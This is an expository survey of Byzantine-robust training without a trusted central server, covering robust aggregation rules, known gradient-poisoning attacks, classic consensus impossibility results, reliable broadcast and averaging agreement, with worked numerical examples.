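# Byzantine robustness in decentralized, peer-to-peer and asynchronous machine learning

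## How training works with and without a central server

Byzantine robustness is the ability of a group of computers to complete a shared task even when some of them send false or arbitrary messages. In machine learning, the task is training a model. Each machine computes an update to the model from part of the data, the system merges the updates, and a single bad participant can spoil the result for all. Most published defences rely on one trusted central server to merge the updates. Other systems have no such server, run several copies of it on untrusted machines, or merge each update as it arrives. The standard defences lose some of their guarantees in these systems.

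The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree by messenger whether to attack, while some of them are traitors. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call the resulting threat model one of the hardest to guard against. A Byzantine node is a participant that may send anything. It may collude with other Byzantine nodes, and it may know the data, the algorithm and the current model of every participant. A node may be Byzantine because it has a faulty memory chip or because a saboteur controls it. All other participants are called honest nodes, which means only that they follow the protocol. However, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, specify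 that Byzantine nodes cannot alter the state of an honest node or tamper with messages between two honest ones. Here, n is the number of nodes, f is the number of Byzantine nodes among them, and d is the number of parameters in the model.

### Gradient descent on a star

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data and moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction.

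The work is easy to share, because the average of many independent estimates is more accurate than any one of them. In a star topology every worker talks only to one central server. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual round. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers, worker i computes a gradient g_i on its own batch and sends it back, and the server applies the average with a step size η:

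x ← x − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n) / n

Federated learning, in which phones or hospitals keep their data on site, uses the same layout, often with several local steps between rounds.

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which sum to 4 and average 1. The fifth worker is Byzantine, and its operator wants the server to use −10. It sends 5 × (−10) − 4 = −54, and the average becomes (4 − 54)/5 = −10. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine worker can make any fixed weighted sum of the inputs equal any value it chooses, in any number of dimensions, as long as no weight is zero. Extra honest workers don't help, since the attacker can send a larger number. However, Yang and colleagues point out that such a large gradient is likely to give the attacker away.

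### Substitutes for the average

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits the influence of a minority of inputs. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) define a standard for such rules in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. Suppose f of the n inputs are Byzantine and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest inputs. The expected squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest inputs should then be at most c · (f/n) · ρ², for some constant c. They also show that no rule can guarantee an error of smaller order than (f/n) · ρ², because it cannot know which inputs are honest.

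For each parameter, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values, drops the same fixed fraction from the top and bottom, and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value from each end leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, with mean 0.93. If the rule drops at least f values per end, every remaining value lies between two honest values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that with s data points on each machine, no algorithm for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum) can get its error below the order of (1/√s) · (f/n + 1/√n), and that the trimmed mean reaches that order under mild conditions. Adding machines shrinks the 1/√n term, but not the f/n term if the share of attackers stays the same.

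The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, which is 1.0 here. It requires an honest majority but no estimate of f. Its weakness is that, even without an attacker, it differs from the mean when honest values are skewed, and adding workers does not close the gap. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. They also trained 16 honest workers on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Median-based rules stalled at 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%.

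Clipping keeps every input but shortens the long ones. In Karimireddy and colleagues' centred version, the server starts from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, and computes each input's offset from v. It shortens any offset longer than a radius τ to length τ, then adds the average offset to v. With v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the four honest offsets are −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the attacker's −54.9 becomes −0.5, and the output is 0.88. No single input can move the result by more than τ/n, which is 0.1 here. The server can also process inputs one at a time, which is convenient when they don't all arrive together.

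Two standard attacks work within these limits. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) keeps the false values within the spread of the honest ones. With 24 of 50 workers corrupted, each false coordinate is 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean, where a few honest values also fall. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced inner product manipulation, which uses values that point against the honest mean. For example, honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.1, but adding false values of −4 and −2 brings the median of all five to −0.1, so the model moves in the direction that increases the loss.

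Worker momentum is the usual defense against small pushes that add up over many rounds. Each worker sends a running average m_i instead of its latest gradient, and updates it by m_i ← (1 − β) · g_i + β · m_i. With β = 0.9 this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Averaging largely cancels honest noise but not a steady push in one direction, so false values become easier to distinguish and an aggregation rule can limit their effect. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some such use of history is necessary. A method that treats every round's inputs as anonymous keeps an error proportional to f/n and to the gradient noise, however long it runs. The proof that momentum is safe assumes that the same nodes stay Byzantine throughout. If attackers can take over different identities each round, the same lower bound on error applies to every algorithm.

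### Layouts without one trusted centre

Researchers use "distributed" and "decentralized" inconsistently. Yang and colleagues use "distributed" for systems with a server and "decentralized" for systems without one, and warn that other authors swap the two. Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, use "decentralized" for both kinds and "distributed" only for peer-to-peer systems. Papers on Byzantine robustness without a server mostly follow Yang and colleagues' usage.

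In gossip, each node holds its own copy of the model. It takes a gradient step on its own data and then mixes its copy with those of its neighbours:

x_i ← Σ_j w_ij · x_j

The mixing weight w_ij is the share that node i gives to what neighbour j sends. A node's weights, including the one it gives itself, sum to 1, and honest neighbours give each other equal weights. If all nodes are honest and the network is connected, repeated mixing alone brings every copy to the overall average. A Byzantine neighbour can control a node's local average just as the fifth worker controlled the server's. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) add in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that the poisoned value then spreads through later rounds.

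All-reduce gives every peer the full average without routing everything through one machine. In the butterfly version, each of n peers cuts its gradient into n slices. Peer 1 collects everybody's first slice, averages them and sends the result to all, peer 2 does the same for the second slice, and so on. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for a model with d parameters, each peer transfers an amount of data of order d, whereas a parameter server must handle order d · n. For 100 peers and a billion parameters, each peer sends about 2 billion numbers, while a server would have to receive 100 billion. All-reduce is less secure in one respect, because every peer acts as the server for its own slice and can return a false average. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a technical primer for a network of paid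 contributors, says that the plain scheme offers no easy way to validate participants and copes badly with unreliable ones.

Another design keeps the star layout but replicates the central server on several machines, some of which may be Byzantine. The protocol in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) needs at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f Byzantine servers, but only 2f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers. With four servers and seven workers, it can tolerate one Byzantine server and three Byzantine workers. The stricter requirement for servers matches the limit for Byzantine agreement, which requires that fewer than one third of the machines be Byzantine.

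Asynchronous training changes the timing and can leave the star as it is. A synchronous round lasts as long as its slowest worker. In asynchronous SGD, as Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, set it out, the server applies each gradient on arrival and sends the new model back to that one worker, which starts again at once. A worker that needs one second per gradient then makes ten updates while a ten-second worker makes one. The slow worker's gradient belongs to a model that has since moved on. Its staleness is the number of updates that the server applied between the moment the worker read the model and the moment the server uses its gradient. (Otsuka and colleagues count the gradient's own update as well, so their delay is one higher.)

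### What a trusted server supplies unnoticed

The robust rules above depend on five services that the server provides.

- The same message for everyone. All workers start a round from identical parameters because one trusted machine sent them. A Byzantine peer can send a different value along each of its links, which is called equivocation. Honest nodes may then apply the same rule to different inputs and end with different models. Protocols for reliable broadcast exist, but He and colleagues note that they are unavailable when nodes can reach only their neighbours.

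- A view of all updates. A median over 100 workers tolerates 49 attackers. A gossip node with three neighbours, two of them Byzantine, has lost its honest majority even if those two are the only attackers in the network. How many attackers a system tolerates now depends on the shape of the graph. In all-reduce the view is narrow in another way: a peer receives everybody's numbers, but for one slice only.

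- One clock. In the protocol of Blanchard and colleagues, the server replaces a missing gradient with zero and moves on, which is possible only because rounds have an end. Without rounds, nobody can tell a slow worker from a silent one. A Byzantine worker also need not compute anything, so it can send updates far faster than honest workers do, and rules that count one vote per worker no longer apply.

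- A membership list. The fraction f/n means something only if somebody controls who belongs to the n. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which an open network cannot easily do, and there one attacker can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack). Some systems give up the server but keep the list. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report an open run that trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, with 669 joins and 607 departures. No central machine drove the training itself, yet a single gatekeeper program admitted every newcomer.

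- Sometimes, clean test data. In the baseline that Baruch and colleagues attack, the server scores each new model on a test set and returns the best one at the end. A peer can test a neighbour's model only on its own data, and if the two nodes hold different kinds of data, an honest model may score badly. Where the training data are public, peers can recompute each other's gradients instead, and the difficulty becomes who checks whom, how often, and who checks the checkers.

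### Noise, heterogeneity and the spectral gap

Guarantees for training without a server depend on how much honest nodes' gradients differ and how well the network connects those nodes. The gradients differ partly by chance, because each node draws random batches. The noise σ² bounds the expected squared distance between a node's batch gradient and the gradient on all of that node's data. Larger batches reduce this noise, and averaging over 100 independent samples divides the variance by 100.

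The remaining differences between honest gradients arise because the nodes hold different data. Heterogeneity ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between each honest node's full-data gradient and the mean of those gradients. For two honest nodes with full-data gradients 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the average squared distance is 1. Larger batches and momentum don't remove these differences, so an attacker can still hide among them after the sampling noise is gone.

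On a graph, the number of attackers is a poor measure of their influence. He and colleagues observe that one Byzantine node with heavy links to everyone can do great damage, while many with light links may do almost none. The Byzantine weight b, which they write δ_max, measures this influence as the largest total mixing weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours.

For the network there is the spectral gap γ, a number between 0 and 1 for how fast plain gossip brings honest nodes together. Two definitions are in use. He and colleagues arrange the honest nodes' mixing weights in a matrix, after moving any weight meant for a Byzantine neighbour onto the node itself. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1, and it belongs to the state in which all nodes already agree. The other eigenvalues are the factors by which one round of mixing multiplies different patterns of disagreement.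 The gap is

γ = 1 − (size of the second-largest eigenvalue),

so each round shrinks the honest nodes' distance from their average to at most 1 − γ of what it was. A disconnected honest network has γ = 0. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) defines the gap the same way.

Gaucher and colleagues start instead from the Laplacian matrix L of the honest subgraph. Its off-diagonal entries are −w_ij, and each diagonal entry is the sum of that node's edge weights. One round of gossip then reads x ← x − ηLx, where η is now the step size of the mixing. If the honest nodes form a connected graph, exactly one eigenvalue of L is zero. The smallest of the others is the algebraic connectivity μ2, which is low when the graph is easy to cut in two. Their gap is

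γ = μ2 / μ_max,

with μ_max the largest eigenvalue of L. The two definitions coincide if the mixing step is exactly 1/μ_max, and otherwise they can differ. Take four honest nodes in a ring, each giving a third of its weight to itself and a third to each neighbour. The first definition yields 2/3 and the second 1/2. For a ring of twenty nodes with the same weights the values are about 0.033 and 0.024, and plain gossip needs some 21 rounds to halve the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement. A bound with γ² in the denominator would change by a factor of about 1.8 on that ring through the choice of definition alone.

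## Agreement among machines that may lie

Without a trusted server, honest nodes have to find out from one another which numbers they are all working with. Computer scientists had studied this problem, which they call agreement or consensus, for decades before it came up in machine learning. They proved limits on how many Byzantine nodes a group can tolerate, and several of those limits also apply to training.

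### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease) reduces agreement among n generals to the case of a single sender. A commanding general sends an order, attack or retreat, to n − 1 lieutenants, and some of the n generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. To combine n opinions, each general takes a turn as commander and sends their own. All loyal generals then hold the same list of opinions and apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. In training, the opinions would be gradients and the rule might be a trimmed mean.

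Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat, whatever the other one reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make the loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders. Voting doesn't help, because each lieutenant has one message in favor of each order.

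The limit for larger groups follows from this case. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it, with each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, which the method tolerates, so the three could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible. Hence n must be at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit holds even if the lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time that a loyal commander gives.

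Four generals can tolerate one traitor by adding a round of messages. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant forwards it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it now holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant holds at most one false value, so the majority is the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and forward what they received, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. With more traitors, the method is recursive, and each lieutenant forwards the order by acting as commander in a smaller run that tolerates one traitor fewer. The number of messages per order grows quickly, from 9 with four generals and one traitor to 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors.

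Signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit. If nobody can forge a signature and everybody can check one, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander, and two different orders signed by the commander prove that he is a traitor. Each loyal lieutenant signs and forwards every new order, so all loyal lieutenants end up with the same set of orders and choose from it by a fixed rule. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of traitors. It also works on sparse networks, as long as the loyal generals form a connected graph. However, a signature proves only who sent a value, so a Byzantine node can still sign a harmful gradient, and a median over the agreed list still requires an honest majority.

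### Agreement without a clock

Both methods assume that a general can tell when a message is missing. In an asynchronous system, there is no upper limit on how long a message or a computation may take, so a crashed machine looks the same as a slow one. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement in such a system, even on a single bit. The result holds even if no machine lies, the network eventually delivers every message, and the only possible fault is that one machine stops.

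The proof shows that bad timing can postpone the decision forever. A state of the system is "open" if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes.

Some starting state must be open. Otherwise, every starting state would have a fixed outcome, and some two that differ in only one machine's input would have different outcomes. But if that machine never takes a step, the others cannot tell the two states apart and must decide the same way in both.

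From any open state, the system can deliver any given waiting message and still be in an open state, though it may have to take other steps first. Suppose this failed for a message to machine p. Then there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message fixes the outcome at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. If a different machine takes the step between them, the order of the step and the delivery makes no difference, so a state fixed at 0 would lead to a state fixed at 1, which is impossible. If p takes the step, suppose p pauses before taking it. The others have to decide without p, since it may have crashed. But p can then resume, and the outcome would still depend on which step p takes first, even though the others have already decided.

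Repeating this argument gives a run in which every message arrives but no machine ever decides. The theorem doesn't mean real systems usually get stuck. Fischer and colleagues suggest getting around it by assuming something about timing or by requiring a decision only with probability 1.

### Settling for close values

A third way is to give up on identical values. In 1986 Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, defined approximate agreement by two conditions. The honest nodes must finish with numbers within a chosen distance ε of each other, and each of these numbers must lie within the range of the honest starting values. In each round every node sends its number to all the others and takes a trimmed mean of the numbers it holds, with f dropped from each end. (For f above 1, it averages only every f-th remaining number, counting from the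 lowest.)

Take three honest nodes with values 0, 4 and 10, and one liar. The liar sends −100 to the first node and +100 to the third.

- The first node holds −100, 0, 4 and 10. It drops −100 and 10 and averages 0 and 4, which gives 2.
- The third node holds 0, 4, 10 and 100. It drops 0 and 100 and averages 4 and 10, which gives 7.
- The second node ends up somewhere from 2 to 7, whatever the liar sends it.

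The range of honest values falls from 10 to 5, and all of them are still between 0 and 10. The liar told different nodes different things but did not stop the others from converging.

In a synchronous system with n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes, up to f of them liars, each round divides the range of honest values by at least ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1. This factor is 2 for four nodes and one liar, and 8 for ten nodes and one liar. Dolev and colleagues prove that no other rule of this form guarantees a larger reduction in a single round. Each node calculates how many rounds it needs from the range of values it receives at the start. Liars can cause unnecessary rounds by inflating this estimate, but they cannot make it too low, because the received values include all the honest ones.

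The method also works without a clock, but it then needs more nodes. A node cannot wait for all n values, since f of them may never arrive, so it continues after receiving n − f. Two honest nodes may then hold lists that differ in up to 2f places, because of f false values and f honest values that reached only one of them. Dolev and colleagues require n to be at least 5f + 1 in this case. Abraham, Amit and Dolev (2004) later reduced this to 3f + 1 in *Optimal Resilience Asynchronous Approximate Agreement* by preventing faulty nodes from sending different values to different nodes.

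### Networks with missing links

The methods so far assume that every node can reach every other. In gossip, a node receives values only from its neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) adapts trimming to this case with a rule called weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR). Each node compares its neighbours' values with its own. It drops the f highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f, and likewise the f lowest of the values below. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain. The number f is the most Byzantine neighbours that any honest node may have, so the whole network may contain more than f Byzantine nodes.

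Ordinary connectivity does not guarantee that this rule works. Suppose there are two groups of ten nodes, and each node is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. One group starts at 0, the other at 1, and f is 1. Each node has only one neighbour with a different value, drops that value as suspicious, and keeps its own. The groups never agree, even though no node is Byzantine and disconnecting the graph would require removing ten nodes.

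LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a stricter property. A graph is r-robust if, for every two non-empty, non-overlapping sets of nodes, at least one set contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that set. The graph with two groups is only 1-robust. W-MSR brings the honest nodes to agreement if the graph is (2f + 1)-robust. This works because, if the honest nodes with the highest values form one set and those with the lowest form another, some node in one of these sets has at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside its own set. At most f of those neighbours are Byzantine, so at least f + 1 are honest. If the node is in the high set, these honest neighbours have lower values. The node drops at most f low values, so it keeps at least one that pulls it down.

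The graph must be at least (f + 1)-robust for the rule to work, which leaves a gap between this necessary condition and the sufficient one, (2f + 1)-robustness. A complete graph of n nodes is n/2-robust, rounded up, so the sufficient condition requires 4f + 1 nodes, while Dolev and colleagues need only 3f + 1. Robustness is also hard to check because the definition covers every pair of disjoint sets of nodes, and a graph of twenty nodes has about 1.7 billion such pairs. Conditions based on a graph's eigenvalues, discussed later, are easier to compute.

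### From numbers to vectors

A model is a vector of d parameters. The obvious approach, running approximate agreement on each parameter separately, can produce a vector that lacks a property all the honest vectors share. Vaidya and Garg (2013) give an example in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*. Three honest nodes hold the vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), which are probability vectors because their entries sum to 1. Agreement on each entry separately may end at (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Every entry lies within the honest range, but the entries sum to 1/2, so the result isn't a probability vector.

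The natural requirement for vectors is that the result lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two points this is the line segment between them, and for three points in a plane it is a triangle. Meeting this requirement takes many more nodes. If one of the n inputs may be false, any group of n − 1 inputs could be the honest ones, so the result must lie in the hull of every such group. If three inputs are the corners of a triangle, leaving out one corner at a time gives the three sides, and no point lies on all three. Three nodes are therefore too few in two dimensions, and the same argument shows that d + 1 nodes are too few in d dimensions.

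Vaidya and Garg prove that exact agreement with a clock is possible if and only if n is at least the larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. The proof of sufficiency uses Tverberg's theorem that (d + 1)f + 1 points can always be divided into f + 1 groups whose hulls share a point. The f liars cannot be in all f + 1 groups, so at least one group is entirely honest and the shared point lies in its hull. Without a clock, a node must proceed with only n − f inputs, so even approximate agreement requires at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes. Simple iterative exchange, in which nodes repeatedly swap their current vectors and compute new ones, requires (d + 2)f + 1 nodes with a clock and (d + 4)f + 1 without one.

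The method needs too many nodes to be used for neural networks. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has around 23 million parameters, so tolerating a single liar would take more than 23 million nodes. Finding a suitable point is also hard, because Vaidya and Garg's linear program has a set of constraints for every possible group of n − f inputs, and the number of groups grows very quickly as f grows with n. For networks with missing links, *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the graph, but the two do not match when d is above 1, so the theory is incomplete.

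Gradient descent needs a result close to the average of the honest gradients, but that result doesn't have to lie in their convex hull. A coordinate-wise trimmed mean may be close to the average even when it falls outside the hull.

### Reliable broadcast

In a system without a clock, nodes can use reliable broadcast to prevent others from sending them conflicting information. The standard protocol, from *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocols* (Bracha, 1987), needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine ones. It does not need signatures on the vectors, but each node must know which neighbour sent each message.

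1. The sender sends its vector to all nodes.
2. On receiving a vector from the sender, a node sends an "echo" of it to all nodes. It does this only once per broadcast.
3. When a node has echoes of the same vector from more than (n + f)/2 nodes, it sends all nodes a "ready" message for that vector. It also does so, if it hasn't yet, when f + 1 nodes have sent it "ready" for the same vector, since at least one of those must be honest.
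4. When a node has "ready" messages for the same vector from 2f + 1 nodes, it accepts the vector.

Two honest nodes cannot accept different vectors. Any two groups of more than (n + f)/2 nodes share more than f members, so some honest node would have to echo both vectors. If one honest node accepts a vector, all honest nodes eventually do. At least f + 1 of the "ready" messages it received came from honest nodes, and these messages also reach everyone else. Every honest node then sends "ready" too, so each receives the 2f + 1 messages it needs.

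Suppose there are four nodes, and a Byzantine sender D sends 100 to A and B but −100 to C. A and B echo 100, and C echoes −100. Nobody can accept −100, because that requires three echoes and at most C and D will echo it. If D echoes 100 to A alone, then A sends "ready", but B and C each have only two echoes of 100 and one "ready" message. If D stops there, nobody accepts anything. If D also sends "ready" to B, then B has two "ready" messages and sends its own, C does the same, and all three accept 100. The protocol doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, since a dishonest sender can leave everybody waiting forever. It also doesn't check whether 100 is a sensible value.

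Broadcasting one vector this way takes (n − 1)(2n + 1) messages, because the sender sends n − 1 messages at the start and each of the n nodes sends an echo and a "ready" message to all the others. With ten nodes, that is 189 messages. If all ten broadcast a vector, the total is 1,890, compared with 90 for a plain exchange. A full round takes a number of messages of order n³ instead of n², and in the simplest version each message carries all d numbers. Cachin and Tessaro (2005), in *Asynchronous Verifiable Information Dispersal*, reduce the amount of data by sending coded fragments of the vector, but each broadcast still takes a number of messages of order n².

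### Averaging agreement and collaborative learning

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) worked out how much agreement training requires. In their setting, no node is trusted, honest nodes may hold different kinds of data, and the attacker can delay any message for any finite time. Every node can message every other node. Nodes can also verify who sent a message, which excludes Sybil attacks.

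They define a new problem, averaging agreement. Let h = n − f be the number of honest nodes and Δ the largest distance between any two honest input vectors. An algorithm solves the problem with constant C if, for any number N chosen in advance,

- the honest outputs are within Δ/2^N of each other, and
- the average of the honest outputs is within C · Δ of the average of the honest inputs.

For randomised algorithms, the bounds apply to expected squared distances. Any point in the convex hull of the honest inputs is within Δ of their average, so a solution to the hull problem would give a C of at most 1. But averaging agreement also allows points outside the hull, and the number of nodes it requires does not depend on d.

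El-Mhamdi and colleagues define collaborative learning by a similar pair of conditions. The honest nodes must finish with models within a chosen distance δ of each other. At the average of these models, the gradient of the average honest loss must have a norm of at most (1 + δ) · C · K. Here K measures heterogeneity, as ζ² does, but K is the largest distance between two honest nodes' gradients at the same parameters, while ζ² is an average. The gradient would be zero at a point where the loss is flat, so C · K is the error that remains.

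The main theorem is that the two problems are equivalent, meaning that a solution to either gives a solution to the other with essentially the same C. To turn a solution for averaging agreement into one for learning, all nodes start with the same model and repeat four steps.

1. Each node computes a gradient on its own data, using larger batches as training goes on.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on the gradients. In iteration t they choose N so that the results differ by at most 1/t of the original spread.
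3. Each node updates its model with its own result.
4. The nodes run averaging agreement once more, this time on the models, with N = 1, which at least halves the distance between them.

The last step is needed because the gradients still differ slightly after step 2, which could make the models drift apart over many iterations. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so a gradient computed at one model may be useless for another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/t and that the number of iterations needed is of order 1/δ³. If all nodes draw data from the same distribution, a version without step 2 is enough, and the remaining error can be made as small as desired.

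To prove the other direction, we use a learning algorithm to average the nodes' vectors x_1, …, x_h. Each node j takes as its loss ½‖θ − x_j‖², half the squared distance from the model θ to its vector. The gradient of this loss is θ − x_j, so two nodes' gradients differ by exactly as much as their vectors do, and K is at most Δ. The gradient of the average loss is θ minus the average vector, so a learning algorithm that makes this gradient small finds a point near the average.

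The second direction means that limits on averaging are also limits on learning. If no algorithm can average better than some constant C, no training method can do better either, however it uses its gradients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove two such limits for asynchronous systems.

One requirement is that the number of nodes, n, must be at least 3f + 1, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes. If n is 3f or less, the honest nodes can be split into two groups of at most f each, and the attacker can delay all messages between the groups. Each honest node then hears only from its own group and from the f Byzantine nodes, which all send the same vector z. The node cannot rule out that the Byzantine nodes are the honest ones and all started with z, while its own group is dishonest. In that case the only correct output is z, so the attacker can make every honest node output any vector it chooses.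 This argument holds even if nodes can prove who sent each message.

The other limit, on accuracy, is that C cannot be below 2f/h. Suppose one of ten nodes is Byzantine. Seven honest nodes hold 0 and two hold 1, so the honest average is 2/9. The attacker sends 0 and delays the messages of one node that holds 1. The others see eight zeros and one 1, which could be false, so the nodes that hold 0 have to output 0. The remaining nodes must come close to them, so they all end up 2/9 away from the honest average. With a clock the corresponding limit is f/h, or 1/9 here, so the lack of a clock doubles the unavoidable error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their asynchronous limits also apply when there is a trusted server. The server therefore doesn't lower this limit on error, though it can save the work of keeping the models together.

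They also give two algorithms for averaging agreement without a clock. In minimum-diameter averaging, a node waits for q vectors, where q is at most n − f. It then chooses the group of q − f vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two, and averages them. A Byzantine vector can remain in this group only if it is about as close to the honest vectors as they are to each other. The algorithm requires n to be at least 6f + 1. When f is a very small share of n, its constant approaches 3f/h, which is 1.5 times the lower limit.

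Keeping the tightest group of values fails with six nodes and one liar. Suppose the honest values are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker sends the two nodes at −1 a value slightly above −2 and delays one of the 1s. These nodes then see roughly −2, −1, −1, 0 and 1. The first four values are the tightest, so the nodes discard the honest 1 and end up near −1 again. The attacker does the reverse to the two nodes at 1, and the honest nodes hardly move. Finding the tightest group is also slow, because a node that waits for 26 vectors and discards 5 must compare 65,780 groups. A faster variant, in which each node discards the f vectors farthest from its own, requires n to be at least 7f + 1.

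The other algorithm combines reliable broadcast with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and needs only 3f + 1 nodes, the fewest possible. Reliable broadcast ensures that two honest nodes never hold different vectors from the same sender, but they might hold vectors from different sets of senders. The algorithm therefore adds the witness mechanism of Abraham, Amit and Dolev. Each node reports which n − f vectors it has accepted, and the others wait until they have accepted all the vectors on the lists of n − f nodes. Any two honest nodes will then both have accepted every vector on at least one honest node's list, so they share at least n − f vectors. Each node takes the trimmed mean of the vectors it holds, and the nodes repeat the exchange.

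This algorithm's weakness is accuracy. Its constant C is 4f/√h, because trimming each coordinate separately lets small errors add up across coordinates. For 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, the formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a guaranteed C of about 4.2, compared with 0.69 for minimum-diameter averaging and a lower limit of 0.22. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual errors may be much smaller. With a clock, minimum-diameter averaging would need only 4f + 1 nodes, and the trimmed-mean algorithm only 2f + 1. Because 2f + 1 is below the generals' limit, the trimmed-mean algorithm must then rely on signatures or some other way to stop a node from sending conflicting values.

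In their experiments, El-Mhamdi and colleagues mainly measured how much slower the algorithms were than plain averaging among all nodes. They trained image classifiers on ten machines with f = 1. Minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower in the version for identically distributed data and almost three times slower in the version for differing data. Reliable broadcast with trimming was a little more than ten times slower, and twice that in the version for differing data. In a separate run with seven machines, the algorithms followed the same learning curve as plain averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that both algorithms discard outliers, which may include an honest node whose data represent an unusual minority.

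## Robust averaging between neighbours

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithms require every node to be able to message every other node, and each training step takes several exchanges. In most algorithms for sparse networks, by contrast, a node receives models only from its neighbours, usually once per step, and its protection depends on how it combines them.

### The common loop

He and colleagues and Gaucher and colleagues train with the same loop, and most other methods fit it too, apart from the momentum. In each step, every honest node i

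1. computes a gradient on a batch of its own data and uses it to update its momentum m_i,
2. takes a provisional step, x_i ← x_i − η · m_i,
3. sends the new x_i to its neighbours and receives a vector from each of them, and
4. combines these vectors with its own by a robust rule, which gives its model for the next step.

The nodes exchange models instead of gradients because they have no common model at which to compare gradients. This makes false vectors harder to recognise, because separate training adds to the differences between honest models.

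*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that if step 4 is a plain average, one Byzantine node can add any vector v to the model of any honest node, even one that is not its neighbour. Each honest node on the way divides the false vector by its number of neighbours plus one, so the attacker multiplies v by all of these factors in advance. If the target is three links away and each node on the path has four neighbours, the attacker adds 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times v to its own message, and v arrives three steps later.

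The median, like W-MSR, can leave two groups of honest nodes stuck on different values. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, give an example with two groups of three nodes. Each node takes the median of three copies of its own group's value and two copies of the other group's, so no node ever changes its value.

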